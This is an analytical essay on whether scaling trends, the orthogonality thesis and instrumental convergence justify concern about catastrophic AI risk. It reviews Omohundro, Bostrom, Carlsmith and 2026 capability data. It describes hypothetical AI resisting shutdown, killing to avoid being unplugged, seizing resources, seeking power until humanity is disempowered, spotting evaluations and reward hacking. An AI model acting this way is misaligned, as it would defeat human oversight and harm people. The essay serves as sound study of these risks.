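# Whether scaling, orthogonality and instrumental convergence support AI-specific risk beyond trend extrapolation

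## What the three arguments claim and what would count as more than extrapolation

Some researchers and philosophers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the philosophical arguments and found little agreement on the odds. Some writers treat extinction as the default outcome, some think it unlikely but worth taking seriously, and some doubt that the risk deserves even that much concern. In the disputed scenario, an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users don't want it to, which researchers call misalignment, and people fail to stop it. This could happen without anyone misusing the technology.

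Much of the case for AI-specific risk rests on three claims. The first, scaling, is that AI systems become more capable with more computing power, more data and larger models. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. The third, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals have reason to seek some of the same things, such as survival and resources. Critics reply that these claims only extend present trends, or that they describe dangers already familiar from companies, states and earlier technologies. Whether either objection succeeds depends on exactly what the three claims are and how much of the argument rests on each.

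### The three claims

The scaling claim began with measurements of how a model's prediction error changes with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such measurements. The risk debate uses a broader claim, that larger inputs yield systems that can do more. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, makes a version of this claim central to its view of where AI is heading. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, the group extended the trends in computing power, electricity and data to 2030, looked for bottlenecks in each, and judged that developers could probably overcome them.

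The other two claims came from reasoning about goal-seeking systems in general. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a harmless goal does not make an AI system harmless. His recurring example is a robot that plays chess. The robot can't win games once it is unplugged, so if it chooses plans by how well they serve its goal of winning, it will choose ones that keep it running. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that if the roboticist seems likely to keep trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in a goal about chess counts against murder. The robot also has a reason to acquire money, which would pay for chess books and tutors, and computing power, which would allow deeper search, if necessary by robbing banks and breaking into computers. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant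 tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, drew on economics and gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws and, in the limit, would act as an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that scores every outcome and picks the action with the best average score, weighted by probability.

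Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses the form that most later writers use. He distinguished final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, might have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating more digits of pi.

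Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He leaves open whether a fully rational agent would recognise moral truths and act on them. His claim requires only that a system could be extremely good at achieving its aims while lacking whatever else full rationality involves. He allows exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely developers are to produce a given combination or how hard it would be to build.

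The instrumental convergence thesis supplies some predictions where orthogonality seems to remove them. Bostrom's statement has two parts. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations; and for that reason many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal.
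- Keeping its final goals intact, because a future self with different goals would work for something else.
- Better reasoning and more information, because they improve its decisions.
- Better technology, because it turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resources, because almost any project uses them.

Each comes with qualifications. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent that arrives late among equally strong rivals may find nothing left worth acquiring. Bostrom also avoided Omohundro's word "drive", because an action can serve many different aims without anyone having a drive to do it, as with filing a tax return. He was less convinced than Omohundro by the economic argument, since an agent that does not expect to meet anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to remove them all.

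Neither of these early papers made much explicit use of the idea of power. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that later writers have grouped most of the items on such lists under that heading, since survival, resources and knowledge all add to what an agent can do. In formal work, including several attempts to prove theorems on the subject, power now means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, while in the argument for catastrophe it means control that an AI system could use against human interests. Someone who learns to drive, for example, gains power in the formal sense without threatening anyone's control over the future.

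### Where the claims enter the argument for catastrophe

None of the three claims mentions catastrophe. To get there a writer has to set them inside a longer argument, and the version that most of the later literature discusses is that of Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. And that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. The argument then has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it and each of which Carlsmith assigned a probability. The short labels come from Thorstad (2026),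 in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. By 2070:

1. Possibility: building such systems becomes technically possible and affordable.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build versions that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build versions that would do so and still look attractive to deploy.
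4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems do meet such inputs, and their unintended pursuit of power has a large impact, on the order of $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Scaling supports the first premise most directly. Carlsmith defends that premise only briefly, and the few data points he offers include a model by Cotra, which starts from estimates about the human brain, extends the scaling trends of machine learning, and gives "transformative AI" by 2070 a probability above 65%. Scaling also supports the second premise, since a company that can gain capability by spending more on computing has a reason to spend. But the second premise is about incentives to build *planners*, and Carlsmith's main argument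 for those is that planners are useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a campaign all involve choosing actions for their expected results, so people will want systems that can do this. He adds that planning might emerge in training even if nobody intended it. He is wary of his own reasoning here, because he thinks arguments of the form "humans do this task by planning, so a machine must too" have a poor record.

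Bales and colleagues use the orthogonality thesis to defend the third premise, that alignment is difficult, against the objection that any system clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to want decent things. If the thesis is true, developers cannot count on a system's intelligence to give it good goals, though they might still find good goals easy to instil by other means. Tarsney therefore treats orthogonality and the difficulty of alignment as separate assumptions. His reconstruction of the argument needs both to conclude that developers should not be extremely confident, before they deploy a capable agent, that they have trained some default tendency out of it.

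Instrumental convergence is meant to give the argument more support, at the third and fourth premises. On Thorstad's account of the reasoning, misaligned systems will seek power because power helps with so many goals, and alignment is difficult because it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve. In an example from Carlsmith, designers want an AI system to supply electricity to two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. This misalignment could kill people, but it does not threaten humanity's future. The problem would be different in kind if the system broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it. Instrumental convergence is the proposed reason to expect the first kind of problem to turn into the second. Carlsmith's formulation is narrower than Bostrom's.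 It covers only systems with his three properties whose planning already serves a faulty objective, and it describes what to expect from them by default.

The last two premises need more than the three claims provide. For power-seeking to end in disempowerment, the systems have to succeed, and Bales and colleagues list three ways they might: through abilities far beyond any human's, through their numbers, since software is easy to copy, or because people give them control of useful things such as military drones. The sixth premise is a value judgement. Bales and colleagues also point out an assumption underlying both of Bostrom's theses, that advanced AI systems will have goals. If they don't, both theses could be true without applying to them.

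### Two kinds of inference

For the critics' first reply, trend extrapolation means predicting the future by extending a measured series or by using the frequency of similar past events. For example, Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. The best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month. Adding 14 points a year would have predicted about 151 for September 2025 and 165 for September 2026, with no theory of why scores rise. The prediction depends on which series is extended, since models without this kind of reasoning gained only 6 points a year. Extrapolation can also be reassuring, as when someone reasons from past technologies that AI probably won't end civilisation because none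 of them has.

A structural argument derives what a system would do from its general features, such as having goals and choosing means to them, rather than from a record of its past behaviour. For example, a machine sent to fetch coffee is more likely to succeed if it keeps running until the errand is done. The machine can work this out, and it chooses actions by whether they help with the errand, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. The same reasoning applies to delivering parcels or proving theorems, though it fails for a few odd goals, such as switching oneself off.

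*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the argument from instrumental convergence step by step. It argues that the steps provide a reason, which other reasons may outweigh, and that the inference needs substantial further assumptions to support the view that shutting down AI systems will be catastrophically difficult.

Structural arguments are also open to evidence. Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim. One can imagine a version of his electricity system that plans skilfully to favour one town but never considers plans that involve seeking power, perhaps because training discouraged them. Experiments can help to settle whether real systems resemble the machine in the coffee example.

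### The independence test and the specificity test

The critics' two replies suggest two tests for every premise. A premise passes the independence test if it gives a reason for concern that no measured trend supplies. One way to check is to imagine that nobody had ever plotted an AI benchmark and see whether the reason would still hold. A premise passes the specificity test if its reason for concern applies more to advanced AI than to people, firms or other technologies. This can be checked by replacing "AI system" in the premise with "company" or "nuclear reactor" and seeing how strong the reason remains.

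The result of the second test can depend on what AI is compared with. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to defeat the people containing it, whereas a strategic agent with conflicting objectives would. This distinguishes AI from reactors but not yet from ambitious people, and Carlsmith remarks that his general warning about creating agents much more intelligent than humans would apply in similar ways to new biological agents.

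The reasoning about shutdown passes the first test because it does not depend on any trend, but in its bare form it fails the second because it is not specific to AI. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) extends the same logic to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. A firm that wants to sell shoes has a reason to avoid bankruptcy, just as the chess robot has a reason to avoid being unplugged.

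Conversely, a worry can be specific to AI yet rest entirely on extrapolation. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that leading systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Its original data showed that length doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, ten doublings would take just under six years and bring leading systems from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 1,000 hours, roughly half a working year. Someone might fear that such systems could run a long cyberattack unaided. This worry is specific to AI because no person or firm improves at anything like that rate, and it is extrapolation because the forecast has no basis without the measured trend.

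Together, the instrumental convergence and scaling arguments come closer to what worries people about AI, which is that systems whose abilities are growing fast would have a reason to resist shutdown. This concern is specific to AI only because of the growth, so that part depends on how far we can trust the measured trends.

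## Scaling: what measured trends do and do not predict

The most regular trend in AI is in prediction error. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns only by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss at that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Scaling laws describe the average loss over a large body of text that the model did not train on.

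### From size and data to prediction error

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. When neither data nor computing power was the bottleneck, each tenfold increase in parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.84. Similar rules held for data and computing power, and the network's proportions had little effect. A developer could therefore fit a line to the results from small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it. The researchers advised putting most extra computing power into bigger models. Under their advice, a developer with ten times the computing power would build a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

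Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected that advice. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and matched the training schedule to the length of each run, which the earlier work had not done. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla used as much computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the text, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. They also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

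L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083. The same steps for the data give 0.163. Adding these two terms to E gives a loss of 1.937. The table shows what happens when a developer multiplies both parameters and data by ten, then by ten again. The computing power needed grows roughly with the product of parameters and data, so each step requires about a hundred times more.

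| Parameters | Tokens | Computing power | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 |

The first hundredfold increase cuts the loss by about 6%, which means the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. The next hundredfold increase cuts it by half as much. The constants are also less certain than their decimals suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the original plots and got a better fit with E at about 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37.

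### From prediction error to abilities

A rise from 14.4% to 16.3% sounds small, and the formula does not give the loss at which a model learns to do arithmetic or break into a computer. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which abilities seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters did much better.

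Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model has an independent probability p of getting each token right, it passes with probability p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 60%. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the right option first.

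This matters less for risk than it might seem. A cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if one of them goes wrong, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for someone worried about cyberattacks. If the underlying skill improves smoothly, researchers have something to measure in advance, but later work suggests that it doesn't always improve smoothly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring.

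In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which lists the losses of the company's own models alongside what those models could do. He reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and writes that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. OpenAI measures these losses on its own internal code, so they are not comparable with the values for Chinchilla. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. On his account, then, even an exact forecast of the loss would not have let people predict which abilities would appear at which loss.

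Pachocki nevertheless proposed the loss, which he calls log-perplexity, as a shared speed limit. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

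*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the scores Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the score rose by 22 points, more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of the leading models. A loss limit of 0.88 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability "but not an upper bound".

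Pachocki had conceded part of this, noting that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without reducing their loss. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. So the original scaling law described very little of OpenAI's progress for most of the period in which models learned to reason at length and work as agents. Capability is also only loosely tied to computing power. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, and Faisal reports that outsiders had assumed far more.

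The scaling law for loss may still hold wherever it held before. But the broader claim in the risk debate, that larger inputs yield more capable systems, now needs support from direct measurements of capability.

### Capability trends in late 2026

The best score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* had been rising by 14 points a year, and extending that trend to November 2026 gives about 167. Epoch AI's November 11 newsletter put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, about half a year ahead of the trend, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top. The previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, had been close to the trend. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists its score as 166, and the newsletter lists it as 169.

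Recent models have beaten the earlier trend, but two models are not much evidence of a new one. The scores are uncertain by several points. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is as wide as Fable 5.2's lead over the line. An earlier jump also did not carry over to the next model. *Over eight months of progress in two* found that Claude Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's own trend, but a reader replied that the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the line through Anthropic's previous models, within the margin of error.

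A speed-up in 2024 is better established. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to the analysis as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the researchers attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. A forecast that extended the pre-2024 trend would have badly underestimated capabilities in 2026.

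METR's measure of task length is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the source of the seven-month doubling time, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early 2026 revision of its tasks, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months, up from roughly threefold a year before 2024.

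METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

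Measurements from real workplaces show a similar split. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents finish the company's own research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The agents still failed more than half of these tasks, although METR's measure had suggested they would be reliable at that length. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard the organisation sets for an employee.

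In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a task AI can handle in practice, and that the gap is growing. He attributes this to benchmark designers needing tasks that a computer can mark, when real work is messier. This is a good objection to treating the time horizon as the length of any job an AI can do. It is a weaker objection to the claim that abilities are growing quickly, because the success rates inside OpenAI are also rising quickly.

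### Amodei's extrapolation and how a curve can bend

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasons from these trends in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He starts from a decade in which AI systems improved steadily as developers added computing power and training tasks. He writes that three years earlier, models struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code, and that some of the best engineers he knows now hand over almost all their coding to them. He argues that if the exponential continues, which he grants is not certain, it can't be more than a few years before AI is better than people at essentially everything. He adds that AI already speeds up the building of its successors, so progress may be faster than the steady curve implies.

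This is plain extrapolation. Amodei needs no premise about what AI systems want, and in the same essay he criticises the argument that they will seek power by default. Progress in mathematics and coding over the year since has supported his forecast. The weak point is the step from the measured series to "essentially everything", because no point on any existing scale corresponds to that. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no good scale of AI capability. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating wherever it occurs, but nobody has shown that one point on a benchmark is always the same amount of improvement. A curve that looks exponential on one measure may look like a straight line on another, and neither shape shows how far there is to go.

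The curve could also flatten. Hoffmann's formula already implies diminishing returns, and running out of data would make them worse. If training data were capped at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts that even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.853, which is worse than the 1.814 it predicts for a model with ten times Chinchilla's size and data. Developers now have far more text than that, but the supply is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue.

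Reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than computing budgets. At first it took a tiny share of those budgets, so developers could multiply it by ten, and then by ten again, without spending much more in total. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget, so *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that reinforcement learning also uses compute inefficiently. In pretraining a model learns from every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens to find out only whether its final answer was right. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, which is consistent with the weak results on METR's judgement tasks.

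The curve could also bend upwards if AI does more and more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to find out. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's pace of development had very roughly doubled, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

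Another explanation is that each company got the same boost at a different time. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the 2024 speed-up on Epoch AI's index was a speed-up by OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope doubled as well. If large-scale reinforcement learning had doubled the pace and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the leading edge should now be moving at four times its old speed. It isn't, which makes a single boost per company look more likely. If so, Anthropic's recent acceleration is a one-time increase and gives little reason to expect another. The public data can't yet rule out either explanation, and they lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

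### What capability leaves open

Even if the steepest of these forecasts is right, it does not predict how the resulting systems would behave, because the formula has terms for size and data but none for goals. A model with a lower loss is better at predicting the text of both fraudulent emails and warnings about them. Which of these it tends to write for a user depends on its later training and the instructions it gets.

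The limited evidence on how behaviour changes with scale is mixed. According to IT之家, scores on Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fall as the company's models get bigger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Taken at face value, more capable models behave better. Kaplan warns that models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Pachocki expects this problem to grow as losses fall. Kaplan also thinks that a limit that applied only to pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score in unintended ways. On that view, two equally capable models could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

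Scaling mainly supports the first of Carlsmith's six premises, that dangerously capable systems will become possible, so it has a limited effect on his overall estimate. If progress in 2026 raises a reader's probability for that premise from 65% to 100%, the product of the six probabilities rises by only about half, provided the other five don't change. A reader who thought catastrophe very unlikely because alignment seemed easy would still have reason to think it very unlikely.

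The other five might change, because speed matters to alignment too. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but not quickly enough to keep up with the fastest possible progress in pretraining. If important abilities also arrive without warning, developers will have to work out how to test for them after the model exists. This concern is specific to AI, but it fails the independence test because it depends entirely on how fast the measured trends run. It is also a concern about having too little time to find and correct bad goals, and capability curves give no reason to expect such goals.

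## The orthogonality thesis: whether intelligence constrains goals

Capability curves do not show what goals a system will have, but this would hardly matter if intelligence brought good goals with it. Developers could then make AI systems safe by making them clever enough. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis deny that intelligence works this way. Their thesis can mean three things, though, and how much it adds to the case for AI risk depends on which one they mean:

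- Possibility: for more or less any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist.
- Equal odds: a highly intelligent agent is about as likely to have any one final goal as any other.
- Development: the methods developers use to make AI systems intelligent leave it open what goals those systems will have.

The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, including harmful ones. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that harmful goals would be common among intelligent AI systems, or that training leaves their goals to chance.

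### Which reading Bostrom and Armstrong defend

Bostrom argues only that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He thinks some goals are more likely than others, because it would probably be easier to build a system that only calculates digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower claim and concedes that the thesis, taken literally, is false. He makes exceptions much like Bostrom's, for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and for goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take the agent twenty years to check. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He does not think his arguments prove this for agents that people could build, so for those he claims only that high intelligence puts "extremely little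 constraint" on goals. He expects real developers to aim for a narrow range of goals, and writes that for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals.

Neither paper contains an argument that all goals are equally likely, and it is hard to say what that would mean. "Make paperclips" could count as one goal or as a thousand, one for each size of clip, and the odds would change with the count. Yet people do infer this stronger claim from the claim that any goal is possible. A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive* objects that the possibility reading is trivially true and does not show that all goals are equally likely, or that advanced AI will have goals at all.

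The argument for catastrophe depends on the development reading. Carlsmith's premises concern systems that companies would have strong incentives to build and deploy, and a paperclip maximiser that could exist but that no realistic training process would produce poses no threat. The argument doesn't require every combination of intelligence and goal to be equally likely. In a comment on *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, another reader calls the practical version of the thesis obviously false, because some combinations are much easier to build than others. That is a good objection to equal likelihood, but it doesn't refute the development reading, because it doesn't settle whether the easier combinations are the safe ones.

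### Why skill at finding means does not settle ends

The main argument that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal is that planning works the same way whatever the plan is for. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips. They would study metals, build factories and look for cheaper wire, just as they do for products they care about more. An agent that valued paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning without the alien's offer.

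The people in this example still want the money, so the example shows only that planning skill transfers from one goal to another. Armstrong tries to show that the skill could also belong to an agent with a strange final goal. He imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If an AI of human-level ability with some goal G is connected to the oracle, it can ask about each option and choose whichever serves G best, so the combined system pursues G with superhuman foresight.

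Someone who thinks no superintelligence could have goal G must therefore think that nobody could build such an oracle, or that it would always trick the system using it. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, because any superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions, and it would be odd if that skill disappeared whenever the goal changed. They must also think that a society would fail to build an efficient agent with goal G even if it had a million years, vast resources and every motive to succeed. Armstrong also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry, which implies that greater skill would not change its goal.

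This is a strong case for possibility, but weaker evidence about systems that learn their abilities and dispositions from the same data. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that, for this reason, the thesis does not apply to language models. He starts from the fact that an intelligent agent has too many options to consider them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible 500-word answers, far more than any computer could compare. An agent therefore needs a way to ignore almost all of them, and Heylighen argues that people use values to do this. Language models instead choose plausible next words, and they learn what is plausible from human writing, which reflects human values throughout. Given the opening "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong". Asked to design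 a paperclip factory, it will not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training, except perhaps commentaries on Bostrom, makes that a plausible next step.

The first half of this argument proves less than Heylighen wants. He gives chess as another example of a search too large to complete, since about 30 moves at each of about 60 turns allow roughly 4 × 10^88 possible games. Yet chess programs play far better than people do, because they estimate which positions are likely to lead to a win and ignore most of the other games. Those estimates involve no ethical judgment. An agent needs to know what is relevant to its goal, and that may have nothing to do with what is good.

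The second half seriously challenges the development reading. If developers make systems intelligent by training them on human writing, the systems may also learn some human values. But Heylighen accepts that pushing a model hard to maximise a single measure would bring back the danger, because the model would learn to exploit loopholes in the measure. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, which trains models to score well, so his reassurance depends on how much of the effect of training on human writing remains after reinforcement learning.

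### The objection from moral realism

A more ambitious objection would apply to any superintelligence, however it was trained. It starts from moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. If moral realism is true, the objection goes, a system that surpasses people in physics and mathematics should also surpass them in discovering moral facts. It would discover that human lives matter more than paperclips and act accordingly.

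In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means only skill at prediction and planning. Derek Parfit, a philosopher who defended objective reasons, described a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though he knows exactly how much the agony will hurt. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and one might expect a clever enough agent to recognize that a passion for paperclips is irrational too and drop it. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, but replies that he could still be superb at prediction and planning.

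The objection assumes that moral facts exist and that an intelligent agent can learn them. It also assumes that knowing them motivates the agent, a view called motivational internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines this view as a necessary link between sincerely judging an action wrong and having at least a minimal motivation not to do it. Requiring only minimal motivation weakens the objection, since a slight reluctance to kill people might not outweigh a strong desire for paperclips.

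In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) takes the objection seriously partly because many experts accept its assumptions. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

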